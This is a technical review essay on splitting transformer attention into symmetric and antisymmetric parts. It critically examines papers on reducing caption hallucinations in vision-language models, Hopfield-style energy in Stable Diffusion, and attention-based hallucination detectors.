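A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors, puts them before the text prompt and passes everything through a decoder-only language model. Its captions often mention objects that aren't in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure of this called CHAIR, which searches each caption for 80 kinds of objects and their synonyms, such as "player" for "person." An object counts as hallucinated if it is in neither the image's object labels nor its human-written captions. CHAIR_s is the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR_i is the percentage of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

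When Tiwari and colleagues edited the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR_s fell to zero, a perfect score, because the model's output collapsed and no caption contained a recognizable object. Editing the middle layers also lowered CHAIR_s, but the number of objects per caption rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.67, so the lower score there doesn't come from naming fewer objects.

The published CHAIR_i values, around 65 percent, are hard to believe. *SAKED* (Li, Kong et al., 2026) reports 9.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 7.8 percent for InternVL3. Prompts and image samples can differ between studies, but the values also fit poorly with the rest of the paper. In one test on 2,000 images, the unedited Qwen model had a CHAIR_i of 66.6 percent and a CHAIR_s of 28.8 percent. With 2.54 objects per caption, the captions that contain hallucinations would have almost six hallucinated objects each on average.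 CHAIR_s looks more plausible, though a mistake in matching objects could affect both measures.

### Removing the strongest components

For the full edit, Tiwari and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of M and delete the three strongest lookups ("modes") from every head in the middle third of the layers. The symmetric edit deletes the three eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, and the antisymmetric edit deletes the six largest singular values of A, which form three planes. As a control, they delete three randomly chosen modes of M. None of this requires training data, and the edited model runs as fast as the original. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are:

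| Edit | CHAIR_s | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.44 | |
| Full edit | 28.56 | -2.88 |
| S only | 29.53 | -1.91 |
| A only | 31.60 | +0.16 |
| Random modes | 31.33 | -0.11 |

The full edit removes hallucinations from about three captions in a hundred, and editing S alone achieves two thirds of that reduction. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that hallucination comes mainly from the symmetric part and that the antisymmetric part carries no signal about it.

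The full edit hardly affects Qwen's general abilities. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, falls from 51.56 to 50.89. Doubling the strength of the edit, which reverses the three modes instead of deleting them, lowers that score by almost eight points.

The random control is limited because it matches the number of deleted modes but not the size of the change. Three random modes out of 128 hold on average 2.3 percent of M's squared norm, and the three strongest always hold more. Tiwari and colleagues also deleted the weakest modes of S and A, which had no clear effect on hallucination, but these deletions change M even less than the random ones do. In a separate test of word probabilities, they used a random change of matched norm, which would be a more useful control for CHAIR too.

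### Smaller effects in two other models

The full edit reduces CHAIR_s by 9 percent in Qwen, and the average reduction over the three models is 4.0 percent. Pixtral-12B's reduction is about 1 percent, which leaves just under 2 percent for InternVL3-8B. Editing S alone again recovers about two thirds of the gain in InternVL3. The appendix gives confidence intervals for Qwen and Pixtral but not for InternVL3. For Pixtral they are:

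| Edit in Pixtral-12B | Change in CHAIR_s | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full edit | -0.36 | -0.85 to +0.17 |
| S only | -0.06 | -0.41 to +0.32 |
| A only | -0.10 | -0.50 to +0.32 |
| Random modes | -0.17 | -0.56 to +0.21 |

All four intervals include zero. Editing S alone recovers between an eighth and a sixth of the full edit's gain, depending on whether we use the main results or this table, and it does worse than the random control. The full edit has a clearer effect on Pixtral's CHAIR_i, which changes by -0.83 (interval -1.26 to -0.33), but this is the measure with the implausible values.

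The main results also include the claim that the antisymmetric edit is the worst of the three in every model. For Pixtral, the claim relies on a CHAIR_s of 35.09, compared with 34.00 for the random control. In the table above, the two scores differ by only 0.07. The other Pixtral values in the two tables agree to within a few hundredths, so 35.09 is probably a misprint.

For InternVL3 and Pixtral separately, Tiwari and colleagues chose the number of deleted modes that gave the lower CHAIR_s. Choosing a setting by its score makes the effect look larger than it is, which matters when the effect is only 1 or 2 percent. Testing the chosen setting on new images would remove this problem.

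### Does the antisymmetric part have no effect?

Even in Qwen, the evidence against A depends on how many of its modes one deletes. On 1,000 images, where the unedited model has a CHAIR_s of 32.75, the changes were:

| Modes deleted | Change in CHAIR_s |
|---|---|
| S, 1 | -2.38 |
| S, 3 | -2.17 |
| S, 5 | -2.93 |
| A, 2 | -1.41 |
| A, 6 | -0.12 |
| A, 12 | -1.67 |

The main comparison uses six modes of A, the setting with the smallest effect. The confidence interval for that effect runs from -0.92 to +0.62. The paper gives no intervals for two or twelve modes, but if they are about as wide, both would exclude zero. A larger search on 500 images also varied the strength of the edit. At the best settings, CHAIR_s fell from 31.44 to 24.78 with the full edit, 27.28 with S and 28.16 with A, so editing A achieved about four fifths of the reduction from editing S. Picking the best of many settings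 exaggerates all three effects, but the search doesn't support the claim that A carries no signal.

There is better evidence that the symmetric edit has a real effect. Deleting the three modes of S at 30, 50, 70 and 100 percent strength changed CHAIR_s by -0.56, -1.02, -1.39 and -2.17. A steady response like this is unlikely to be noise. The table also shows that a single mode per head accounts for most of the effect, so it would be worth finding out what these modes respond to. If their eigenvalues are negative, for example, they don't match similar tokens.

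### What changing only the queries does

A more basic problem is that Tiwari and colleagues don't apply the symmetric edit as designed. They change only the query weights, because all three models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key weights (seven heads in Qwen). Changing the keys for one head would therefore change them for the others too.

Let D be the intended change to M, and E the change to W_Q. The new query-key matrix is

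(W_Q + E) W_K^T = M + E W_K^T.

They choose E so that E W_K^T is as close as possible to D. Ignoring a small term they add for numerical stability, the least-squares solution is

E = D W_K (W_K^T W_K)^-1.

The change that actually reaches M is therefore

E W_K^T = D W_K (W_K^T W_K)^-1 W_K^T = DP.

Here P is the projection onto the column space of the key weight matrix W_K. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in this space and removes the rest. In Qwen, this space has 128 of the 3,584 dimensions of the token vectors.

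The projection leaves the full edit unchanged, so the model receives exactly the intended change. Each deleted mode has the form σuv^T, and v lies in the span of the key weights because M = W_Q W_K^T. Therefore DP = D.

For the symmetric edit, D is symmetric, but the transpose of DP is PD. The installed change is symmetric only if DP = PD, which means that D must map the span of the key weights into itself. Nothing in the construction of S ensures this. Suppose the edit deletes one eigenvector p of S with eigenvalue λ, so that D = -λpp^T. The model receives

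DP = -λp(Pp)^T,

which gives every query the right sensitivity to p but lets keys respond only to the part of p inside the key span. If c is the squared length of Pp, a fraction c of the intended squared norm survives, and the symmetric share of what survives is (1 + c)/2. When half of p lies in the key span, the installed change is half as large as intended in squared norm, and a quarter of it is antisymmetric.

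The verb-subject head M = uv^T, with u and v perpendicular, shows how badly this can go. Its key weights span only the direction v, so P = vv^T. If we try to delete all of S, the installed change is

-SP = -(uv^T + vu^T)vv^T/2 = -uv^T/2.

If we try to delete all of A instead, it is

-AP = -(uv^T - vu^T)vv^T/2 = -uv^T/2.

Both edits halve the original lookup. An experimenter who compared them would find equal effects and might conclude that S and A contribute equally to the behavior, although the experiment never separated the two.

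For a general head, MP = M, so the two installed changes are -(M + M^T P)/2 and -(M - M^T P)/2. They differ only in the sign of M^T P, whose size depends on how much the query weights overlap with the key span. With random weights of Qwen's dimensions, the squared norm of M^T P would be about 3.6 percent of that of M. The two changes would then point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.93 between them.

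The paper's edits delete only the strongest modes, and trained query and key weights overlap more than random ones. The symmetric and antisymmetric edits clearly differ in Qwen, since one reduces CHAIR_s and the other, at the chosen setting, doesn't. But we can't attribute this difference to S and A without knowing how the projection changed each.

In one appendix remark, Tiwari and colleagues describe these edits as the closest possible when only the query weights change. They don't mention that the result mixes the two parts, and elsewhere they say that each edit isolates one of them. Computing the symmetric share of DP for every edited head would show how serious the mixing is. A cleaner experiment would add the intended change directly to the scores while the model runs, as Jamil and Kapadia did with their deletions. This would be slower but would avoid the projection.

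All three models also use rotary position embeddings, so M gives the exact query-key score only when the query and key are at the same position. Tiwari and colleagues concede that the edit ignores this.

### From attention to captions

Tiwari and colleagues interpret the deleted modes as general similarity patterns that the model falls back on when the image provides little evidence. To look for a mechanism, they fed the same captions to the edited and unedited Qwen models and compared their attention. In the edited layers, average attention to the image hardly changed, because increases in some heads canceled decreases in others. In the later layers, it rose by about 0.4 percentage points. The symmetric edit had a similar effect, and the antisymmetric edit had almost none.

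The change in word probabilities fits this account less well. With the preceding text held fixed, the full edit lowered the average log-probability of correct nouns by 0.049 and that of hallucinated nouns by 0.004, so it didn't make correct nouns more likely relative to hallucinated ones where a noun came next. Tiwari and colleagues argue that small shifts towards the image add up over the roughly 200 tokens of a caption. One could test this by raising attention to the image by the same amount in the later layers without changing M.

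It is also unclear what mutual similarity between a caption and an image would mean. The image comes first, so the causal mask removes every score where an image token is the query and a caption word is the key.

### The Hopfield energy of a score table

Several of these difficulties don't arise in image generators. Cho and colleagues mainly study Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an image. In its self-attention layers, the tokens are positions in the image, and there is no causal mask, so the model uses both scores for each pair of tokens. The code in their paper computes these scores from M alone, without rotary positions or biases.

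They interpret the two parts of the score table through Hopfield networks, a model of memory from the 1980s. As *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) explains, the classic version has units with values of 1 or -1, which we can collect in a vector q, and a symmetric matrix W of connections built from stored patterns. The network repeatedly replaces q with the signs of the entries of Wq until it stops changing, ideally at a stored pattern. Each state has an energy,

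E(q) = -q^T W q/2,

and the updates never increase it. To see why, suppose one unit changes by δ. The energy changes by -δ(Wq)_i - δ^2 W_ii/2. The update gives δ the same sign as (Wq)_i, so neither term is positive as long as W_ii is not negative.

An antisymmetric W, by contrast, makes the network circulate through states. If W is the toy head's A, with rows (0, 1) and (-1, 0), a network that starts at (1, 1) moves to (1, -1), (-1, -1), (-1, 1) and back to (1, 1). It repeats this cycle forever, and its energy is always zero. Cho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adding random asymmetric connections to a Hopfield network sharply reduces the number of states where it can get stuck.

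To apply this to attention, let T = X M X^T be the score table of an image, and let f be a list of numbers with one entry per position, such as one coordinate of the vectors that a head retrieves. Cho and colleagues define the energy of f as

E(f) = -f^T T_S f/2,

where T_S is the symmetric part of T. The energy is low if positions with high mutual scores have values of the same sign. For the toy head's table, with rows (1, 3) and (1, 1), the energy of (1, 1) is -3 and that of (1, -1) is +1.

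The antisymmetric part T_A adds nothing to the energy because f^T T_A f is always zero, for the same reason that a token's score with itself comes from S alone. So f^T T f equals f^T T_S f, and one can compute the energy without splitting the table.

### Does attention reduce this energy?

A Hopfield network replaces f with the signs of Tf, and the energy is useful because these updates reduce it. Attention instead averages the token vectors with softmax weights, which can be asymmetric even when T_A is zero.

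*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) shows that attention matches the update of a newer kind of Hopfield network, and Cho and colleagues build on this result. That network has a different energy, in which the state is a single query and the stored patterns are the keys. The quadratic energy above describes a whole map of positions, and the match does not establish whether attention reduces that energy.

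With the newer energy, A is not limited to circulation either. Let x be a query token, and hold the other tokens y_j fixed. Consider the energy

-log Σ exp(x^T M y_j).

A gradient step that reduces this energy adds Σ w_j M y_j to x, where the w_j are the attention weights. So one pass through an attention head can be such a step if the head's value and output weights equal its key and query weights. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives attention with shared weights in this way. M can be any matrix here, and its antisymmetric part A contributes to the energy because x and y_j are different vectors. Ordinary models have separate value weights, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

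When all tokens move at once, the conditions are stricter. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) proves that softmax attention reduces a joint energy in the limit of infinitely small steps, for a single head whose value matrix equals S. The proof also requires A to contribute zero to every score between the token vectors, so the theorem covers only cases without circulation. An update that reduces an energy doesn't necessarily follow its gradient. *Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) shows that softmax attention isn't a gradient flow in the sense it studies, even when the query-key matrix is symmetric. Attention becomes a gradient flow if the columns of the attention map are normalized as well as the rows.

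A Hopfield network also repeats its update with fixed connections, so it can settle into a state or circulate around one. Each attention layer in SDXL runs only once per denoising step, and other layers with different weights then change the tokens, and with them the score table, before the next attention update. Because a single update can't settle or circulate, the energy is better understood as a statistic of a head's scores and output than as a quantity the model minimizes.

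### Stability and image quality

A statistic can still be useful if it predicts something. Cho and colleagues use three, all based on the product h = T_S f. One is the energy, with its sign reversed so that higher values mean more stability. The instability fraction is the share of positions where f and h have opposite signs, and the alignment is the cosine between f and h. They generated 1,000 images for each of ten captions and compared these statistics with four measures of the images. The rank correlations over all layers are:

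| Image measure | Negative energy | Instability fraction | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.27 | -0.27 | 0.30 |
| Diversity across images | -0.28 | 0.28 | -0.30 |
| Match with the caption | -0.01 | 0.03 | -0.01 |
| Predicted human preference | -0.07 | 0.05 | -0.07 |

More stable scores go with prettier and less varied images. But the correlations are at most 0.30, so the statistics account for less than a tenth of the variation in ranks. The statistics are almost unrelated to whether an image matches its caption or to its score from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. If the data pool all ten captions, some of the correlations may also come from differences between captions.

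A second test used 1,000 different captions. The fifth of images with the highest alignment had an average ImageReward of 0.69, and the fifth with the lowest had -0.05. This large gap probably arises because the images differ in subject. A crowded scene, for example, may be harder to draw well and may also produce lower alignment, even if alignment doesn't affect quality. The first test avoided this problem by comparing images of the same caption, and it found almost no correlation between alignment and ImageReward (-0.07), though it used only ten captions.

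Cho and colleagues also generated images with only one part of the score table. Images made with T_S alone kept their overall structure, while those made with T_A alone showed irregular fine details. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison. In SDXL, T_S holds about 83 percent of the score table's squared norm, so it should preserve more of the image even if neither part had a special function.

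### Strengthening the antisymmetric part

The intervention multiplies T_A by a number α slightly above 1 and recomputes what the head retrieves. It then multiplies the change in the result by β and adds it to the original result, with a correction to keep the vectors at about the same length. For small changes, this is roughly the same as increasing T_A by a fraction β(α - 1), so an α of 1.05 and a β of 5 correspond to a 25 percent increase.

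Because β is greater than 1, the result may no longer be a weighted average. With β = 5, any position whose attention weight falls by more than 20 percent in the recomputed map gets a negative weight.

On 1,000 captions, the results for some of the settings were:

| α, β | β(α - 1) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 5.64 | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| 1.05, 5 | 0.25 | 5.67 | 0.576 | 0.654 |
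| 1.05, 7.5 | 0.375 | 5.68 | 0.517 | 0.646 |
| 1.10, 6 | 0.60 | 5.73 | 0.353 | 0.644 |
| 1.15, 4 | 0.60 | 5.73 | 0.338 | 0.630 |

The last two settings have nearly the same effect on both image scores, which supports treating α and β as a single control. A mild increase slightly improves ImageReward, and larger ones reduce it. The match with the caption also gets slightly worse.

The aesthetic score rises throughout, while alignment falls. In the unedited images, high aesthetic scores went with high alignment, so the intervention contradicts a simple causal reading of that correlation. If low stability made images less attractive, reducing stability should have lowered the aesthetic score.

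The experiment also doesn't measure the trade-off in the paper's title, because none of the measures reported for these settings captures diversity. A later test with 10,000 images includes FID, which compares the distribution of generated images with that of real ones and is sensitive to both quality and diversity. FID rose from 24.31 to 24.48 and 24.61 at two mild settings (lower is better). These scores give no sign of a gain in diversity, though a simultaneous drop in quality could have hidden one.

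### Repairing the worst images

According to Cho and colleagues, circulation helps images stuck in an incoherent mixture, such as a figure with three legs, and disrupts those that are already good. To test this, they selected the 20% of images with the lowest ImageReward scores. Strengthening T_A with α = 1.05 and β = 5 raised the average score of these images by 0.453. The average over all images rose by only 0.030, so the other 80% must have lost about 0.076 on average. Images in the top 20% got worse.

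Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. An image's score depends partly on chance, and the worst images are disproportionately unlucky ones. Almost any change to the generation process redraws the chance part of the score, so the worst images tend to improve and the best tend to get worse. The natural control would be a random change of the same size to the attention scores, or a new starting noise for the same caption. Cho and colleagues compare their method with rescaling all attention scores equally, but only on example images.

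Cho and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model built entirely from transformer layers, make chance a more likely explanation. They used values of α below 1, which weaken T_A, yet the worst fifth of images still improved by 0.446 in ImageReward with α = 0.95 and β = 3. They present this as evidence that the method works in other architectures. But if circulation frees images from incoherent states, reducing it should not repair them. Running both models with T_A strengthened and weakened by the same amount would show whether the direction of the change matters.

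A sequence-level index, equal to 2 × (symmetric share) - 1, measures the balance of the two parts. In SDXL, it averages 0.655 for the worst fifth of images, 0.663 for a middle fifth and 0.666 for the best. These differences are tiny. Strengthening T_A, which is meant to add circulation, raises the index to 0.659 for the worst images and 0.669 for the best. The scores thus become slightly more symmetric, presumably because the intervention changes the token vectors from which later layers compute their scores.

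An adaptive version uses this index, η, to set the strength of the intervention, replacing α - 1 with (α - 1)η and β with β(1 - η). At α = 1.20 and β = 5, a setting that ruins the images without adaptation, the adaptive version raises ImageReward from -1.486 to 0.568. The unedited model scores 0.487. But the adaptation multiplies the total change by η(1 - η), which is between 0.221 and 0.226 for all the averages above. So it mostly reduces the increase in T_A from 100 percent to about 22 percent, close to the mild settings that already worked. The index may vary more between layers than between these averages, but comparing the adaptive version with a fixed reduction to 22 percent would be a simple check of whether adapting to symmetry adds anything.

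## Attention maps after the softmax: what symmetric measurements cannot see

The edits to vision-language models and image generators changed M or the score table, before the softmax. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026), from Red Hat, splits the attention map, which comes after the softmax. It studies detectors that use attention maps to identify hallucinated answers from language models. Many of these detectors reduce each map to a few numbers, such as its singular values. The paper proves that such numbers don't depend on the direction of attention and proposes a measure of asymmetry, G, to complement them. The proof is correct, but in decoder-only models G doesn't measure direction either.

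### The normalized map and conductance

Let B be a head's attention map for a text of n tokens. Each row of B sums to one. The sum of column j, written d_j, is the total attention that token j receives. Dahlem and colleagues divide each column by the square root of its sum:

Z_ij = B_ij / sqrt(d_j).

For example, if the second of two tokens divides its attention equally, the column sums are 1.5 and 0.5, and

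```
B = | 1    0   |     Z = | 0.82  0    |
    | 0.5  0.5 |         | 0.41  0.71 |
```

The largest singular value of Z is always 1. The second largest, σ_2, is related to conductance, which measures how easily attention weight crosses between groups of tokens. Conductance is defined on a graph where each token appears as two points, one as a query and one as a key, and a line of weight B_ij connects query i to key j. Each group of points has a ratio: the total weight of the lines leaving the group, divided by the total weight attached to the points inside it or to those outside it, whichever is smaller. The conductance φ is the smallest ratio over all groups.

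Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the group contains the first 50, both as queries and as keys. If every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the ratio is 0.52. If every token attends only to itself and the four tokens before it, the ratio is 0.02, because only four tokens in the second half attend to any in the first. Dahlem and colleagues prove that with uniform attention the ratio is at least 1/5 for any division of any text into an earlier and a later part. With a fixed window, the ratio for a division in the middle approaches zero as the text grows. They call low conductance a bottleneck and high conductance diffuse attention, and suspect that either can accompany hallucinations.

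Finding the group with the smallest ratio is intractable for long texts, so they estimate φ from the singular vectors of Z. The Cheeger inequality, a classical result about graphs, justifies this:

φ^2/2 ≤ 1 - σ_2 ≤ 2φ.

When σ_2 is close to 1, conductance must be low.

### Transposing the map

Transposing an attention map reverses who attends to whom. In this section, S and A are the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of Z. The theorem concerns measures that give Z and its transpose the same value, and it is easy to see that several common measures do:

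- The symmetric part of Z^T is (Z^T + Z)/2, which is S again.
- If Z = Σ σ_i u_i v_i^T is the singular value decomposition of Z, then Z^T = Σ σ_i v_i u_i^T, with the same singular values.
- Conductance stays the same because transposing B only exchanges the query points with the key points.

Therefore, no number computed from S, the singular values or the conductance can show which of the two maps a head produced. Dahlem and colleagues also show that all the measures that are unchanged by transposition, taken together, miss only direction, though a single one usually misses much more. The function f(Y) = ||Y - Z||^2 ||Y - Z^T||^2 doesn't change when we transpose Y, and it is zero only if Y is Z or Z^T. So if every such measure has the same value for Z and some other map, that map must be Z^T.

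In a decoder-only model, however, it doesn't matter that symmetric measurements can't distinguish an attention map from its transpose. The transpose of a causal map has tokens attending to later tokens, which the mask forbids. The symmetric part even determines the whole map, since Z_ij = 2S_ij below the diagonal and Z_ii = S_ii on it. The theorem matters more for encoders such as BERT, where attention between a verb and its subject can go in either direction.

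The paper also limits how strongly other measures can react to transposing. Suppose that changing the map never changes a measure F by more than L times the norm of the change. Because Z - Z^T = 2A,

|F(Z) - F(Z^T)| ≤ 2L ||A|| = 2L G ||Z||, where G = ||A||/||Z||.

G is the asymmetry coefficient, and the symmetric share of Z is 1 - G^2. The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator of G to avoid dividing by zero. If G is small, F can hardly distinguish the two directions. No tighter bound is possible, because a measurement of how well a map aligns with the fixed template Z - Z^T attains this one.

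But G doesn't show the direction, because transposing flips the sign of A without changing its norm. Dahlem and colleagues note this, and their proposed next step is to use measures that keep the sign.

### Which detectors are blind to direction?

The paper names three detectors: LLM-Check, EigenTrack and LapEigvals. Only LLM-Check clearly fits the theorem. In *LLM-Check*, Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues compute an Attention Score, the average logarithm of the weights that tokens give themselves. These weights lie on the diagonal of the map, which transposing leaves unchanged. LLM-Check's other internal score and EigenTrack use the model's activations instead of its attention maps, and Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't restrict them.

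They classify LapEigvals as blind to direction because it supposedly makes the map symmetric first. But *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) defines it without that step. Each token's value is the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens, minus the attention it gives itself. In the two-token example, this gives 1.5/2 - 1 = -0.25 for the first token and 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 for the second. For the transposed map, both values are 0. LapEigvals therefore depends on direction, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

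The same problem affects Lookback Lens, which compares a new token's attention to the context with its attention to other generated tokens. Transposing a causal map changes this ratio, because generated tokens then no longer attend to the context, but Dahlem and colleagues count it among the blind measures.

Other detectors treat the map as a graph. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) trains a neural network on graphs whose edges follow the flow of attention, so the network can use direction. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) compares the prompt and response parts of the graph. This comparison doesn't use singular values or eigenvalues, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. But if the edges have no direction, transposing the map doesn't change the result of this comparison either.

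Binkowski and colleagues compared a detector that uses only the diagonal with one that also uses the attention each token receives. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the attention received raised AUROC in 15 of the 18 combinations of three models and six question sets. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, it rose from 0.843 to 0.889. Some of the gain may come from text length, which affects these features. Still, the improvement suggests that it helps to know which tokens receive attention, even in a decoder, where the overall direction of attention is fixed.

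### What G measures under a causal mask

Before the softmax, scores that a decoder never uses distort the split of the score table. After the softmax, the masked entries are zero, which causes a different problem. The formula for the symmetric share holds for any square matrix, so

G^2 = 1/2 - tr(Z^2)/(2||Z||^2).

The trace of Z^2 is the sum of all products Z_ij Z_ji. Under a causal mask, Z is zero above the diagonal, and dividing the columns by positive numbers doesn't change that. At least one factor of each product is therefore zero unless i = j, which leaves

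G^2 = (1 - s)/2, where s = Σ Z_ii^2 / ||Z||^2.

Here s is the diagonal's share of the squared norm. In the two-token example, the squared diagonal entries sum to 1.167 and ||Z||^2 is 1.333, so s is 0.875 and G is 0.25.

Under a causal mask, G can never exceed 1/sqrt(2), or about 0.71, and it can't quite reach this limit because the first token always attends to itself. G is zero if every token attends only to itself. Between these extremes, G depends only on the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of Z, not on where those entries lie. In a text of 100 tokens, a head in which every token attends to the previous one has a G of 0.705. If every token attends to the first token instead, G is 0.704, provided that columns receiving no attention are left at zero. G therefore barely distinguishes two heads that do very different things.

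G therefore measures only how much tokens attend to themselves, relative to the size of everything else in the map. The normalization gives extra weight to tokens that receive little attention from others, especially those near the end of a text. If the last token's attention weight on itself is 0.1, its squared diagonal entry is 0.01 in B but 0.1 in Z.

Dahlem and colleagues come close to this result. They note that G = 0 means each token attends only to itself, and that G stays below 1/sqrt(2) if any token attends to itself. But they prove the limit only for maps whose weights depend on the distance between tokens, and they don't state the general formula or its consequence for G. They present G as a way to detect self-attending heads that conductance can't detect, but a head in which every token attends only to itself also has zero conductance, because its graph splits into separate pairs.

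### Controlling for the length of the answer

Dahlem and colleagues tested their measures on HaluEval (10,000 examples), TruthfulQA (817 questions) and MedHallu (1,000 medical examples). They gave each model a question with a prewritten answer, either correct or hallucinated, and recorded its attention maps. The tests therefore show how a model processes a false answer, which may differ from how it generates one.

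A detector that uses only answer length reaches an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu, and only 0.56 on TruthfulQA. To control for length, they grouped answers of similar length, removed any remaining linear relationship between length and score within each group, and averaged the groups' AUROC values. This reduced some results by as much as 0.28. The control is weakest on HaluEval, where almost none of the shortest answers are hallucinated and almost all of the longest ones are, so only answers of medium length allow a real comparison.

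The main tests used GPT-2, Pythia-160M, BERT and Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model. These are the length-controlled results for two of the benchmarks:

| Model | HaluEval: conductance | HaluEval: σ_2 | HaluEval: G | MedHallu: conductance | MedHallu: σ_2 | MedHallu: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
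| BERT | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The conductance column uses the quarter of heads with the highest conductance. The columns for σ_2 and G use the standard deviation across heads, so they measure how much a model's heads differ from one another.

The abstract gives an AUROC range of 0.62 to 0.84 for conductance and related features. This range matches the results for Pythia-160M on HaluEval, but the full set of results goes down to 0.53. The AUROCs are also biased upward, because Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether a high or a low feature value should indicate a hallucination. AUROC therefore cannot fall below 0.5, and a useless feature will usually score slightly above it.

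The HaluEval results extend to newer models. On SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, conductance and σ_2 reach AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.79, while G stays between 0.54 and 0.65. Conductance seems to detect mainly which tokens receive attention. Scoring each map relative to random maps with the same distribution of attention received lowers conductance's AUROC to between 0.51 and 0.57, while σ_2 still reaches 0.72 to 0.80.

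### Why the sign reverses between benchmarks

On HaluEval, the third of answers with the lowest conductance contained 47.5 percent of the hallucinations on average. On MedHallu, the third with the highest conductance contained 45.1 percent. Dahlem and colleagues interpret these results as two kinds of failure: attention is too concentrated in HaluEval's hallucinations and too diffuse in MedHallu's. They present the reversal as a successful prediction.

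But the theory only shows that a causal mask allows both low and high conductance. It doesn't predict which benchmark should have which problem. Length is a simpler explanation, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones on HaluEval (a correlation of 0.70) and slightly shorter on MedHallu (-0.21). If longer answers have lower estimated conductance, the sign will reverse even if hallucination has no effect on attention. Without length control, conductance reached an AUROC of 0.97 for Pythia-160M on HaluEval, almost the same as length alone.

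The length-controlled AUROC can't rule this out, because choosing the better sign for each result hides the reversal. Within groups of similar length, the sign was consistent for only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Reporting the sign for each length group on both benchmarks would test this more directly.

### The weak signal from asymmetry

G has an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.63 in most tests. The exceptions are Pythia-160M (0.82) and Flan-T5 (0.78), both on HaluEval. One summary in the paper attributes the Flan-T5 result to cross-attention, but it comes from the decoder's self-attention. G isn't defined for cross-attention, where the map is usually not square.

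In the middle layers of Flan-T5's decoder, G falls below 0.5 for correct answers. Dahlem and colleagues suggest that the decoder's attention becomes more symmetric when it successfully uses information from the encoder. But by the formula for G, a value below 0.5 means the diagonal holds more than half of the squared norm. So the decoder's tokens attend mostly to themselves when the answer is correct, although they describe this pattern as a failure in decoders. The pattern may be harmless in Flan-T5 because the decoder can get the information it needs through cross-attention.

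In Pythia-160M, G is about 0.025 higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones in layers 4 to 10. The researchers tentatively suggest that rotary positions favor recent tokens, and that the model has to override this preference to retrieve facts, which makes its attention more directional. But G can't distinguish attention to recent tokens from attention to distant ones. It only shows that tokens attend less to themselves when the answer is correct. The result also doesn't recur in the newer models, so the researchers attribute it to this model rather than to rotary positions in general.

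Adding G to a classifier that already used conductance and σ_2 improved AUROC by 0.012 on average. The improvement was statistically clear in 5 of 15 cases, one of which involved cross-attention. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, the improvement was 0.025, which Dahlem and colleagues attribute to information about direction. But they also say that G contains no such information, so the improvement more likely comes from self-attention. LLM-Check's Attention Score, which uses only the diagonal, does about as well as G on Flan-T5's decoder, with an AUROC of 0.77.

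BERT is the only one of these models without a causal mask, so it is the only one where G can measure asymmetry between different tokens. G's AUROC with BERT is 0.58 on HaluEval and 0.59 on the other two benchmarks.

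## Explaining attention by pairs of features instead

The split describes how a head's scores change when two tokens swap roles. Several other methods identify which feature of the query token matches which feature of the key token. The two features can differ, so these methods can describe a one-way lookup, such as verbs attending to subjects, without dividing it into symmetric and antisymmetric parts.

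### Lookups from the singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD), M = Σ σ_i u_i v_i^T, breaks a head into lookups with strengths σ_i. The query directions u_i are perpendicular to each other, and so are the key directions v_i, but u_i can be at any angle to v_i. These lookups are the "modes" that Tiwari and colleagues deleted from vision-language models.

Suppose verbs (direction u) give subjects (direction v) a score of 3, and subjects give verbs a score of 1. Then M = 3uv^T + vu^T, or

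```
M = | 0  3 |     S = | 0  2 |     A = |  0  1 |
    | 1  0 |         | 2  0 |         | -1  0 |
```

The SVD returns the two lookups with their strengths, 3 and 1. S contains a mutual link of strength 2. Its eigenvectors are u + v and u - v, which represent neither verbs nor subjects. A adds 1 to the score in one direction and subtracts 1 in the other. The split loses no information, but we have to add S and A back together to see what the head does.

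The split describes a token's score with itself more clearly than the SVD does. For example, let M = uv^T - vu^T. The SVD gives two lookups of strength 1, one from u to v and one from v to -u. If a token has components a and b along u and v, the lookups contribute ab and -ab to its score with itself, which is therefore always zero. With the split, this follows directly from the symmetric part S being zero. In a GPT-2 head, using the SVD would mean adding 64 terms that can have either sign, and we couldn't tell from the singular values alone whether any token has a negative score with itself.

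This example also has more than one SVD. Because the two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane can be the query directions. Exact ties are unlikely in trained heads, but when two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can rotate their directions a lot.

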